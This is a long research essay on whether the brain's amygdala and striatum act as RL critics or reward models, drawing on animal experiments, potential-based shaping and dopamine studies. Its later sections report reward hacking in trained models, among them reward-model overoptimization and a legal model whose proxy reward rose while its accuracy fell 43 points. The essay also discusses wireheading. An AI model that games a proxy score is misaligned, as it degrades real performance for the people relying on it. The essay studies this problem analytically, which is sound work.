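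This fits the idea that the cortex stores what comes next and the amygdala stores its value. But the amygdala's value signal could come from either a critic or a model. If X means a sweet, a model values picture A at 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, and a critic without discounting learns the same average. Aquino and colleagues confirmed that a TD model produced almost the same values throughout the task. The identities were also those of pictures, so the results provide little evidence about whether the amygdala predicts tastes.

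In *Evidence for model-based encoding of Pavlovian contingencies in the human brain*, Pauli, Gentile and colleagues (2019) found evidence from brain scans that some parts of the striatum represent which cue will come next and others represent value. The ventral striatum could therefore contain both a critic and something like the saltiness predictor.

Researchers have to change what an outcome is worth to distinguish a critic from a model in the amygdala. Gottfried, O'Doherty and Dolan did this with smells in *Encoding Predictive Reward Value in Human Amygdala and Orbitofrontal Cortex*. After they made one smell less appealing, the amygdala responded less to the picture that predicted it, but not to a picture that predicted another smell. A critic could also have learned to respond this way if people met the less appealing smell again during the test. Aquino's task could test this more strictly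 if patients ate their fill of the sweets halfway through and then saw picture A without any further videos. Cells that work out the value from the expected sweet should respond less the first time the picture appears, while cells that store a value should respond as before.

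## Whether the brain uses its predictions as rewards

When an amygdala cell fires at picture A because a sweet is likely, the brain could be using the cell's output as a reward, like a reward model's, or as an expectation to check against what happens next, like a critic's. The cell might fire identically in both cases, so knowing how a predictor learns doesn't tell us what the brain does with its output.

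### Paying for a prediction or for its changes

Suppose a rat sees a light, and a circuit in its brain outputs 0.8 because food with a reward value of 1 is likely. If the brain uses that output as reward every second, the rat gets a total of 8 from ten seconds of anticipation, far more than from the food. A rat that learned to maximize reward would put off eating and keep looking at the light. If the brain instead uses only the change in the prediction as reward, the rat gets 0.8 when the light appears and nothing while it waits. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same distinction for artificial learners, between rewarding the current score and rewarding an improvement in it.

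Rewarding improvement can go wrong too. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles. It earned reward whenever it rode toward the goal and received no penalty for riding away.

A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to add such bonuses safely. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each situation a score called its potential, written Φ, and adds a bonus at every step:

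bonus = γ × Φ(next) − Φ(now)

Moving away from the goal now costs about as much as moving toward it earns, so riding in circles gains nothing. The discounted bonuses over three steps are:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in between cancel. As the number of steps grows, the first term on the right shrinks toward 0, leaving only −Φ₀. Φ₀ is the potential of the starting situation, which doesn't depend on what the learner does next. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

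The table applies this to the rat, with a gamma of 0.9 per second. The light is already on, and the potential drops to 0 once the rat has eaten.

| What the brain pays for | Eat at once | Wait ten seconds, then eat |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1 | 0.35 |
| Food, plus the prediction for each second of waiting | 1 | 5.56 |
| Food, plus the potential-based bonus | 0.2 | −0.45 |

The bonus lowers both totals by 0.8, so eating at once remains better by the same margin. Rewarding the prediction itself makes waiting look better.

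*Robusta* (2021) restates the full theorem. If the bonus has this form, any policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it. For any other form of bonus, there is some environment where no policy that is best with the bonus is best without it. The theorem doesn't establish how common such environments are, so a brain that used its raw predictions as rewards might have done well enough in most of the situations its ancestors faced.

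The guarantee also requires that the potential depend only on the situation and that the bonus use the same discount factor as the learner. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the task must either go on forever or end in a state that the learner never leaves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds that the potential must stay within limits, or the leftover term might not shrink to 0.

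The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but a brain's predictions change as it learns. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change over time. The extended guarantee doesn't ensure smooth learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

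A critic's TD error is the reward plus γ × V(next) − V(now). This added part has the form of a potential-based bonus, with the critic's values as the potentials, so an actor that learns from TD errors is rewarded for changes in the critic's prediction. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. Rewarding changes in a prediction is thus like using that prediction as a critic's initial values.

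### Working for a cue

Animals will learn a new action just to obtain a learned cue, an effect called conditioned reinforcement. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Rats first learn that a visual cue, such as a light, comes before food. They then get a lever that turns on the cue but brings no food, and they press it repeatedly.

The rats could be pressing because a reward model has made the light a reward, but a critic would also make them press. Suppose the light has a value of 1, the lever has a value of 0, and gamma is 0.9. The first press turns on the light and produces a TD error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the actor becomes more likely to press again. Rigoli reports that the pressing eventually fades, as it should on either account, because the predictor learns that food no longer follows the light.

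The rats might also have pressed because they still expected the light to bring food. Parkinson and colleagues tested this in 2005. They taught rats that a cue meant sugar water, then gave them sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, although they should no longer have wanted the sugar water.

Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself. On this account, the cue acquires a stored value during training, much as in TD learning. That value then becomes part of the reward function, which the animal uses to judge what is good or bad when it plans.

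The experiment supports the first step better than the second. A critic's stored value for the cue would also survive the sickness if the cue had not appeared with it. Pressing would then still produce a positive error, which would strengthen the habit without any planning and without the cue counting as a reward. Rigoli considers the objection that stored values, by definition, can't belong to a reward function, and finds it too strict. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle whether the rats' brains used the value as a reward or only as a critic's prediction.

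Most of Rigoli's other examples also fit both uses. Rats avoid pressing a lever that brings on a cue for shock, and they prefer options that bring on a safety cue, which is a cue that has regularly meant no shock. Suppose the rat's forecast is −0.5 while it might get a shock, and the safety cue raises it to 0. If the brain uses changes in the forecast as rewards, the cue gives a reward of 0.5. If it uses the forecast itself, the cue ends a steady loss of 0.5 per second. The rat should want the cue in either case.

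Varying the length of a cue could distinguish the two uses. An experimenter could give rats two levers, one that turns on a light for one second before food and another that turns on a similar light for ten seconds before the same food. If the brain counts the full prediction as reward every second, the rats should prefer the longer light. If it counts only changes in the prediction, they should prefer the shorter one, because the food comes sooner. A preference for the shorter light would not rule out a very small reward for anticipation.

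Rigoli also suggests why evolution might have made cues rewarding in themselves. Planning every action all the way to food or safety would take too much computation, as it would in chess. It is easier to treat something that usually leads to good things, such as money, as good in itself. The shaping theorem shows a risk in this shortcut. Someone rewarded for every second of having money might never spend it. They would not have this reason to hoard if they were instead rewarded for gaining money and penalized equally for parting with it.

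The report's two main regions, the basolateral amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, both seem to take part in conditioned reinforcement. Studies in rodents and monkeys implicate the basolateral amygdala, and drugs that increase dopamine activity in the nucleus accumbens strengthen conditioned reinforcement. Rigoli's review doesn't establish that either region is necessary for it.

The evidence is more specific for the orbitofrontal cortex. Pears and colleagues found in 2003 that rats with damage there could learn an action that brought a primary reward but failed to learn one that brought a cue. In 2008 Burke and colleagues found that this region links the cue to the food and doesn't represent the cue's own value. Some researchers suspect that the basolateral amygdala represents that value, but Rigoli knows of no comparable test there or in the dopamine connections to the accumbens.

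### Predictions that feed the reward

Marblestone and Byrnes think that learned predictions help produce the reward itself. In his interview with Patel, Marblestone uses embarrassment as an example. He imagines Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, hearing him describe LeCun's ideas badly. Marblestone would feel ashamed, although evolution could not have prepared his brain for LeCun or podcasts.

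In Marblestone's account, the brainstem has crude innate ways to detect status and friendliness, and a predictor that learns from them starts to respond to the thought of LeCun's displeasure. The thought then triggers shame, which lowers the reward, and Marblestone learns to be more careful. The hardwired rule that shame is bad never changes, but learned predictors extend it to new situations, as in his example of the flinch.

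Marblestone cites surveys of cell types in the mouse brain as evidence. The hardwired regions contain many more unusual types than the cortex does, which he would expect if each innate circuit needs its own wiring instructions. The surveys support the idea of elaborate hardwired rules, but they don't show that learned predictions feed into those rules. The salt experiment is better evidence because it suggests that a learned prediction of salt reached a circuit that assigned it a value based on the body's needs.

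Using predictions as rewards in this way doesn't necessarily reward endless waiting. In Byrnes's loop, predictions stand in for the reward during deferral and don't add up as the rat's rewards did, so ten seconds at 0.8 still count as 0.8. But a pleasant thought could hold someone's attention for too long, since thoughts with positive valence tend to persist.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a different arrangement, which LeCun proposed for AI systems in 2022. It includes a cost module with two parts. The intrinsic cost is hardwired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The machine acts to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run, so the critic's predictions guide its actions but don't change what counts as bad.

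LeCun made the intrinsic cost unchangeable to stop the system from drifting toward bad behaviour. He compared this cost to the amygdala, and suggested that pain and hunger come from something like the intrinsic cost, while fear and elation come from something like the critic. But the amygdala learns, so it is an awkward match for a cost that can't change. The brainstem is a closer match, and the amygdala's learned fear would belong with the critic.

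### Emotions and preferences as values

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also linked emotions to a critic's predictions in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

When Patel asked what emotions correspond to in machine learning, Sutskever answered "some kind of a value function thing". He added that there was no great analogy, because value functions then played a small role in AI practice. Later in the interview he made the weaker suggestion that emotions modulate the human value function in a way hardcoded by evolution.

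Sutskever gave two examples of a value function. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. A teenager learning to drive can sense how badly they are driving and correct it without a teacher. In both examples, the prediction helps to judge progress, as a critic's prediction does.

The case of the man with brain damage is weaker evidence for a critic. Someone whose brain no longer produced rewards might also struggle to choose between socks, because neither pair would seem better. Sutskever didn't identify the case or the damaged region, so we also can't learn much from it about the amygdala or ventral striatum.

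Seth Herd, who worked on the dopamine model by Mollick and colleagues, makes a stronger claim in a 2023 post, *Human preferences as RL critic values*. He proposes that people's values may be almost exactly values in the reinforcement learning sense. In his view, the amygdala and related areas act as the critic, and when someone values freedom, the idea of freedom triggers dopamine much as a light does in a rat that expects food to follow it.

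Herd concedes that none of his evidence directly shows that the brain uses its predictions as rewards. Most of the good experiments involve animals and simple predictions, such as expecting food a few seconds after a light. In people, brain scans show similar responses to money and to social rewards. He also cites a 2009 experiment by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, in which monkeys' dopamine cells responded when the monkeys were about to find out how much water was coming, although knowing didn't change the amount.

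The monkey experiment is hard to explain by either use of a prediction alone. Suppose a monkey has an even chance of receiving water worth 1 or nothing, so its prediction is 0.5. News of the outcome changes the prediction to 1 or 0, which still averages 0.5. Rewarding the prediction therefore gives the same average reward with or without the news, and the changes in the prediction average 0. The monkeys seem to need another reason to want the news, such as an innate reward for information.

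Herd is interested in critics partly because they might make AI systems easier to control. If one part of a system determined how much the system valued each idea, engineers could prompt the system to think about human flourishing and then increase the value assigned to it. He notes that the engineers would still have to decide what the system should value and worry about later changes.

One commenter objected that a critic's output isn't the same as a preference. Heroin would strongly excite the commenter's reward circuits, but the commenter doesn't want any. On this view, the aversion is stored in the actor, which has learned from a lifetime of the critic's signals. Herd replied that the critic also evaluates the outcomes people imagine when they plan. Someone who thinks about heroin may imagine withdrawal and squalor as well as pleasure, and the critic can rate the withdrawal and squalor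 badly enough to outweigh the pleasure. The critic's output can therefore also be used to compare plans before any of them is carried out.

### Rewarding oneself by imagining

If imagining an outcome can trigger the critic, people might be able to reward themselves just by thinking. Someone who valued freedom could enjoy imagining it and never try to become free. AI researchers call this kind of shortcut wireheading. Herd raised the problem in his post and suggested that a critic could learn to tell imagining from acting. A rat can learn that a red light means food except when a blue light is also on. Similarly, a signal in the cortex that marks a thought as imagined might cancel the critic's prediction of reward.

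Another commenter thought this didn't explain how a critic could learn to value abstractions at all, or how it would tell reality from imagination. The commenter strongly doubted that such an open-ended critic could work, because it would be too easy to short-circuit, and found a critic tied to basic survival needs or innate social motives more plausible. The commenter added that even social motives could lead people astray if a group sustained itself through its members' admiration for one another.

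Herd replied that real consequences eventually correct daydreaming. Someone who spends the afternoon imagining fresh meat will be very hungry by evening, and the brain then has to work out which decision was the mistake, just as it would after a hunt in the wrong place. Similarly, a person who loses a job after months of arguing online about freedom may come to value both the arguing and the idea of freedom less. Herd also suggested that imagined things produce weaker signals than real ones, so real rewards and punishments outweigh imagined ones in the end.

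Herd's reply works better if the brain uses changes in its predictions as rewards. Suppose the thought of meat has a value of 0.8 and gamma is 0.9 per second. Each second of daydreaming without food then produces an error of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08, and the end of the daydream produces an error of −0.8. These errors lower the critic's value for the daydream, even before hunger sets in. If the brain instead uses the prediction itself as a reward of 0.8 every second, ten seconds of daydreaming produce a total reward of 8, which the later hunger has to outweigh.

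With this correction, every idle daydream about meat will also lower the value of a plan to go hunting, unless the critic can distinguish the two. Herd therefore needs to answer the commenter's second question, but the cortical signals he suggests are still hypothetical.

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx offers another solution in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). He argues that reward signals are evidence about what is valuable and are not themselves what the mind aims for. He compares them to the retinal signals we use to estimate how far away an object is, where the estimate is about the object and not the retina. A person who recognises an optical illusion can disregard it, and a rational mind could likewise disregard a reward signal that it had manufactured.

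De Font-Reaulx shows that TD learning can still reach the right values if the signals are correct on average. It fails if they are systematically wrong, for instance if sugar keeps producing a strong reward signal when healthy eating is what matters. Daydreams would cause a similar error if the brain treated them as real evidence, so his solution also requires the brain to recognise which signals come from imagination.

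## How learning proceeds under each account

A critic and a predictor trained on labels can end up responding identically to a cue, but their responses develop differently during learning. Recordings from an animal that is still learning can therefore distinguish the two accounts even if the responses are the same after training.

### A fixed target and a moving one

Suppose a light comes on four steps before food worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting. A predictor trained on labels learns only when the food arrives. If the light is still on then, or some memory of it is active, the first meal strengthens the light's connection. The label is always 1, so the error halves with each meal, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25.

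A one-step critic learns throughout the delay, but at each moment it learns only from the next moment. The table shows its TD errors, assuming that the animal can't predict the light and can tell the steps of the delay apart.

| Trial | Light comes on | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | Food arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
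| 5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1, the value of the food, apart from rounding. By the fifth trial, the error has spread out over the delay, and its largest part is only 0.38. Until the error reaches the light, its average position moves back half a step per trial (the learning rate times the length of a step).

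With a learning rate of 0.1 and ten steps between light and food, the critic's value for the light stays at 0 for the first nine trials and takes nearly 100 trials to reach half its final level. The predictor trained on labels reaches half its final level in seven trials.

The critic's target also changes when behaviour changes, but the label does not. In Jensen's simulated grid, a program that updated its values while acting on them learned that the cliff was bad before it learned where the goal was. Later, its values were about right along its usual route but still wrong for distant squares it seldom visited.

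### A dopamine signal that moves backward

Schultz, Dayan and Montague found in 1997 that dopamine activity matches TD errors, but they left open whether the burst shifts gradually in time from the reward to the cue during learning. Several teams looked for this shift and didn't find it. Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, reported it in mice, both in dopamine cell activity and in dopamine release in the ventral striatum.

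In an earlier version, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020) studied seven untrained mice that smelled an odour for one second, waited two seconds and got a drop of water. Early in training, dopamine in the ventral striatum was higher late in the delay. After training, it rose as soon as the odour began. While the mice were learning, the peak moved earlier in all seven, by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average.

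The dopamine peak moved faster in experienced mice when an odour that had predicted nothing began to predict water. Mouth movements couldn't explain the shift, because licking peaked about 0.9 seconds after dopamine did and didn't change consistently in timing.

The errors in the table are small, which may explain why earlier teams missed the movement. In a simulation, Amo and colleagues found that a slow sensor makes the movement easier to see because it blurs many small neighbouring errors into one visible bump. The blurring didn't create a moving bump when the simulated learner used Monte Carlo targets, which contain no later predictions.

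A moving bump is therefore good evidence of bootstrapping in the ventral striatum. It is weaker evidence for a critic of reward, because Byrnes's loop would also produce one during deferral.

### Reaching back in one update

A prediction that moves back 4 milliseconds per trial would need 250 trials to move back one second and 150,000 to move back ten minutes. That is far too slow for people, as Byrnes argues using the example of holidays planned a month ahead. In his account, some inputs, such as the idea "I'm getting lunch", last through the delay, so a single update at the first bite can also change the earlier response.

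Someone who imagines a beach in March and lies on it in April can connect the two as long as both moments activate the same idea, even if the idea doesn't stay active in between.

This might also explain why Amo's experienced mice learned faster. A mouse that has learned many odours may already have a lasting internal state for "water is coming", and a new odour only has to activate it. In an untrained mouse, value would have to move back through the delay from the water to the odour. Amo and colleagues suggest something similar, and add that in heavily trained animals the value may jump straight to the cue.

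An input that lasts through the delay helps a predictor trained purely on labels just as much as it helps a critic, so people's ability to anticipate distant events is not evidence of bootstrapping. But if none of the inputs change during the delay, the predictor can't distinguish a ten-minute delay from a one-second delay. Dopamine cells respond less to a smell that predicts water when the water comes later, so some of their inputs must carry information about the delay.

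The standard alternative in reinforcement learning is the eligibility trace, a fading record of which inputs were recently active. Each error changes every connection in proportion to its trace:

new trace = γ × λ × old trace + x

change in weight = α × TD error × trace

Here x is 1 while the input is active and 0 otherwise, and λ is the same setting, from 0 to 1, that engineers adjust in chatbot critics. It is unrelated to the λ in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. When λ is 0, learning changes only the value of the present input. When λ is 0.9, without discounting, a light that flashed ten steps before the food still has 35 per cent of its trace, so it gains value at the first meal. After ten minutes, or 2,000 steps of 0.3 seconds, the trace would be practically gone. Setting λ very close to 1 would preserve it, but then almost everything the animal saw in those ten minutes would share the credit.

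### Learning when nothing happens

In extinction, the metronome beats and no food comes. Each account needs some way to turn this absence into an error.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule sets the label to 0 on a trial without food, so the error is 0 − 1 = −1. In a brain, some circuit has to send that 0 at the right time. If the brainstem sends a label only when food is in the mouth, it never sends a 0, and the dog should keep salivating to the metronome forever. If the brainstem continuously signals whether the mouth contains food, it sends 0s on trials without food, but also during the wait before food in ordinary training, so the predictor would learn to respond only just before the food. PVLV, the rival to TD learning in which the amygdala learns from real outcomes, avoids this by letting the amygdala learn from missing food only when food was due.

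A critic does not have this difficulty, because it learns from a reward of 0 as it does from any other reward. Once the critic in the table has fully learned, a missing meal produces an error of −1 at the moment the food was due. This error travels backward as the positive one did. After six trials without food, the value just before mealtime has fallen to 0.02, but the light's value is still 0.66.

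Byrnes's loop can learn from the absence of food through a change in context or a brainstem override. When the metronome stops, the context changes to silence, for which the predictor's output is low. Because the brainstem is deferring to the predictor, this low output becomes the training target for the metronome, and the dog gradually stops salivating. If the metronome never stopped and nothing else changed, the output would keep serving as its own target until the brainstem overrode it.

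Byrnes illustrates the second case with a story from the psychiatrist David Burns. In high school, Burns wanted to join the stage crew for the musical *Brigadoon* but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher put a 12-foot ladder in the middle of the stage, with nothing nearby to hold, and told him to stand at the top until the fear went away. Burns was terrified for more than ten minutes before the fear suddenly vanished, and he went on to enjoy climbing ladders.

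In Byrnes's interpretation, what Burns saw and thought hardly changed while he was on the ladder, so his fear predictors kept receiving their own output as the teaching signal. Eventually a brainstem circuit responded to the long, uneventful panic by sending signals to calm the body. This override produced a large error, which retrained the predictors.

With a critic that discounts, the fear should have faded gradually instead, because a steady forecast of −1 and a gamma of 0.9 give an error of 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.1 at every uneventful step. But the story is one man's memory of his schooldays. His teacher's reassurance may have calmed him, or his body may have been unable to sustain the panic. The story illustrates how the loop would work, but we can't infer from it whether brains contain one.

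### Looking back from the reward

None of these simple rules explains why an extinguished reaction returns so easily. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose a different kind of learning that would. Their model is called ANCCR, pronounced "anchor", for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". When a reward arrives, the animal looks back to see whether a cue came before it, and updates a record of how often this happens. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the record into a forecast:

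chance that reward follows cue = share of rewards that came after the cue × (rate of rewards ÷ rate of cues)

If a tone plays 40 times an hour and all ten rewards in that hour come after it, the record is 1 and the forecast is 1 × 10/40 = 0.25. When the rewards stop, their rate falls to 0 and so does the forecast. But the record changes only when a reward arrives, so it stays at 1, and the forecast can recover quickly once rewards return. In this theory, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning.

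Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests while measuring dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens in mice. Several went against TD learning:

- Mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times. The dopamine response to the drops grew with experience. A TD error should be largest at the start, when the drops are least expected.
- After extinction, a tone still raised dopamine long after the mice had stopped licking in response to it.
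- In mice that learned about one cue followed by a second and then sugar water, the responses to both cues grew together. In TD learning, the second should grow first.
- Silencing dopamine cells from the second cue until the reward didn't stop mice from learning about the first cue.

The growing response to random drops and the lasting response to an extinguished tone are hard to explain if dopamine carries an error, whether that error is measured against a label or a later prediction. The simultaneous growth of the responses to both cues is evidence only against one-step bootstrapping, since a predictor trained on labels could link both cues to the sugar water as soon as it arrived. The silencing experiment is a problem for critics, and also for Byrnes's loops, because he thinks dopamine carries the loops' teaching signals.

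Jeong's team looked for Amo's moving bump and didn't find it. In both experiments the reward came three seconds after the cue began, so the length of the delay can't explain the disagreement.

### Fewer trials, further apart

The same laboratory later found that mice learn much more from each reward when rewards are rare. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a brief tone and gave them sugar water just over a second later. Mice that waited a minute between trials needed 94 trials, on average, to start licking at the tone, while mice that waited ten minutes needed 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

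Both groups took about an hour and a half in total, so leaving out nine trials in ten did not slow their learning. The rule held for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes. With a gap of an hour, mice learned in 3.6 trials, fewer than with the shorter gaps but more than the 1.3 that the rule predicted.

The number of rewards the mice needed to learn depended on the time between rewards, not the time between tones. When sugar water followed only half the tones, the mice needed about half as many rewards. Similarly, mice shocked a third as often began to freeze at the warning tone after a third as many shocks.

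ANCCR predicts this because its record changes only at rewards, while its estimate of the reward rate changes continuously. For both to cover the same stretch of the past, each reward must change the record more when rewards are rare. Suppose each reward moves the record 1 per cent of the remaining distance to its target when rewards come every minute, and 10 per cent when they come every ten minutes. After an hour, the record has covered 45 per cent of the original distance in the first case and 47 per cent in the second.

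This result counts against the supervised account as well as the critic. The Rescorla-Wagner rule and TD learning, in their usual forms, both apply a fixed learning rate to each experience, so 50 trials should produce far more learning than six. The shock results raise the same problem for the fear predictors that Byrnes places in the amygdala.

Either account could let the learning rate grow with the gap between rewards. Burke and colleagues tried this with a TD model and got a much better fit, though still not as good as ANCCR's. They object that the change is arbitrary, because TD learning updates at every moment and gives no reason to single out the time since the last reward. This objection applies slightly less to a predictor that learns only when labels arrive, since the outcomes already set the timing of its updates.

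Another of their findings is stronger evidence against the critic. In mice that got sugar water half the time, dopamine began to respond to the tone after 25 unrewarded trials, but it took 107 for dopamine to start dipping when no sugar water came. A one-step critic should show the opposite order, because value rises first at the moment just before the reward. PVLV could fit the delay because it has two learning rates.

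### Extra rewards, with and without warning

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defended TD learning in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, using an experiment on 30 mice. The mice first learned that odour A brought water 75 per cent of the time. One group then also got water without warning on trials that had been blank. Another group got the same extra water, but after a new odour, C.

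In both groups, half of all the water now came after A, so ANCCR's record for A should have weakened equally. But only the mice that got the extra water without warning licked less at A. The dopamine response to A fell in both groups, but it fell less in the mice that got C before the extra water.

TD learning can explain the drop through the value of waiting. The burst at A is the jump from the value of the waiting period to the value of A. If waiting is worth 0 and A is worth 0.75, the jump is 0.75. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 0.3, the jump is only 0.45. The explanation depends on how the model represents the time between trials. A version that leaves out that time predicts no change in either group, and a version with perfect timing predicts a fall in both. A network that Qian's team trained by TD learning developed a suitable representation by itself.

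The result supports forward-looking prediction in general more than it supports a critic. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain the result by treating the experimental surroundings as one more cue. Unannounced water strengthens the link between the surroundings and water and weakens A's link with water, whereas water announced by odour C mostly strengthens C's link. However, other experiments have cast doubt on this explanation.

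In reply, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that mice treat different cues for the same water as partly alike. Water after C is therefore still water after a familiar kind of cue, so it weakens the record for A less. They point out that Qian's mice learned about C unusually quickly, which would fit this explanation.

Their new experiment is harder for forward-looking theories to explain. Mice learned that tones A and B each brought sugar water half the time. One group then heard only A, without sugar water, until they stopped licking. A second group also heard A without sugar water, but mixed with trials in which B still sometimes brought it. Both tones then went unrewarded for a while, before each again brought sugar water half the time. The first group responded to A again within a few trials. The second group took as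 long as they had the first time, and 40 per cent of them never relearned.

Perhaps the first group decided the rules had changed and kept the old memory for later, while the second group, still getting sugar water after B, overwrote it. To test this, the researchers gave a third group A alone for five days, then sessions with B and sugar water. If so, the old memory of A should have been safe by then, but these mice also relearned A slowly. In another test, silencing dopamine cells when the reward after B arrived preserved the quick relearning of A.

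Neither a critic nor a supervised predictor should behave this way in its basic form. The Rescorla-Wagner rule changes only the strengths of cues that are present, so sugar water after B can't change what the predictor has stored about A. TD learning has the same limitation, since any eligibility trace for A would have faded days earlier.

The problem also extends to fear. Mice that got shocks without the warning tone during extinction were similarly slow to relearn their fear of the tone. But Jeong's team measured immobility in that experiment, not amygdala activity, so the backward-looking record, if there is one, could be stored outside the amygdala.

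## How each kind of predictor goes wrong

Reward models and critics tend to fail in different ways, so their mistakes are another way to tell the two apart.

### Wrong labels

Supervised learning reproduces whatever the labels contain. If the brainstem signals danger on a quarter of harmless visits to a cave, a predictor trained on those signals settles at 0.25 for the cave, and more training of the same kind won't lower it.

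Animals can learn from false labels, as when rats came to fear a harmless smell paired with stimulation of the periaqueductal grey. Drugs may do something similar in people. Certain opioid receptors signal pleasure, and Redish (2021) points out in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that they respond to heroin even though they did not evolve to do so. A circuit that learned to predict pleasure would rate heroin highly. Its prediction would be accurate, but the pleasure would be a poor guide to what is good for the person. A critic that received the same pleasure as reward would make the same mistake.

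### Optimizing against a flawed score

Even with good labels, a reward model is trained on only some of the outputs that a policy could produce. Training the policy to get higher scores from the reward model will tend to produce outputs that the model overrates.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports early measurements of this. Because human labels would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized answers against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

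The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score, which counted as the truth, rose and then fell. For the best of n answers, the true gain followed this formula:

true gain = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and it measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original policy's usual ones. The constants α and β are fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks when d is α ÷ 2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, keeping the best of 10 answers gains 0.83 and the best of 100 gains 1.00, but the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

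Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If true quality and noise were independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and the score were their sum, then on average half of any gain in the score would be a gain in true quality, so choosing from more answers would still help. Some of the reward model's errors must therefore be larger, or more one-sided, among the answers that optimization favours. An error that affects every answer equally is harmless, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

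More labels help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 labelled comparisons. The best true score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40 per cent.

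The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. But the noise mostly reversed choices between answers of nearly equal quality, so the result doesn't show that a reward model can withstand a consistent bias. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a more damaging case, in which corrupted labels led to correct compliance rules being removed.

Over-optimization can still make a model much worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained to maximize a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the real aim. The proxy reward rose during training, while accuracy on 320 new examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

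Engineers can collect fresh human feedback on the new outputs and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the last.

Animals constantly get new labels. If a rat's predictor overrates a berry, the rat eats the berry and the taste corrects the predictor. In Gao's experiments, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the curves probably exaggerate the danger for a rat choosing food. They may be a better guide to outcomes that a person only imagines, because the person gets no label for those.

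### Critics that inflate their own estimates

A critic spreads its errors to earlier situations. If its value estimate just before a meal is 0.5 too high and gamma is 0.9, learning makes the estimate one step earlier 0.45 too high and the estimate ten steps earlier 0.17 too high.

The problem is worse in Q-learning, a widely used method that estimates a value for every available action. Its target uses the highest estimate among the actions available at the next step, and that estimate is often the highest because random error has inflated it.

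Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each one's estimate is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both estimates are −1 only a quarter of the time, so the higher estimate averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. With ten actions, the highest estimate averages almost 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves more generally that taking the highest estimate can push values upward even when the estimates are correct on average.

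The inflation then accumulates. One step earlier, each action has a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the estimates there are equally noisy, the higher of the two is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 on average. Another step back, it is 1.36 on average, and over a long chain it approaches 5, although no reward ever comes.

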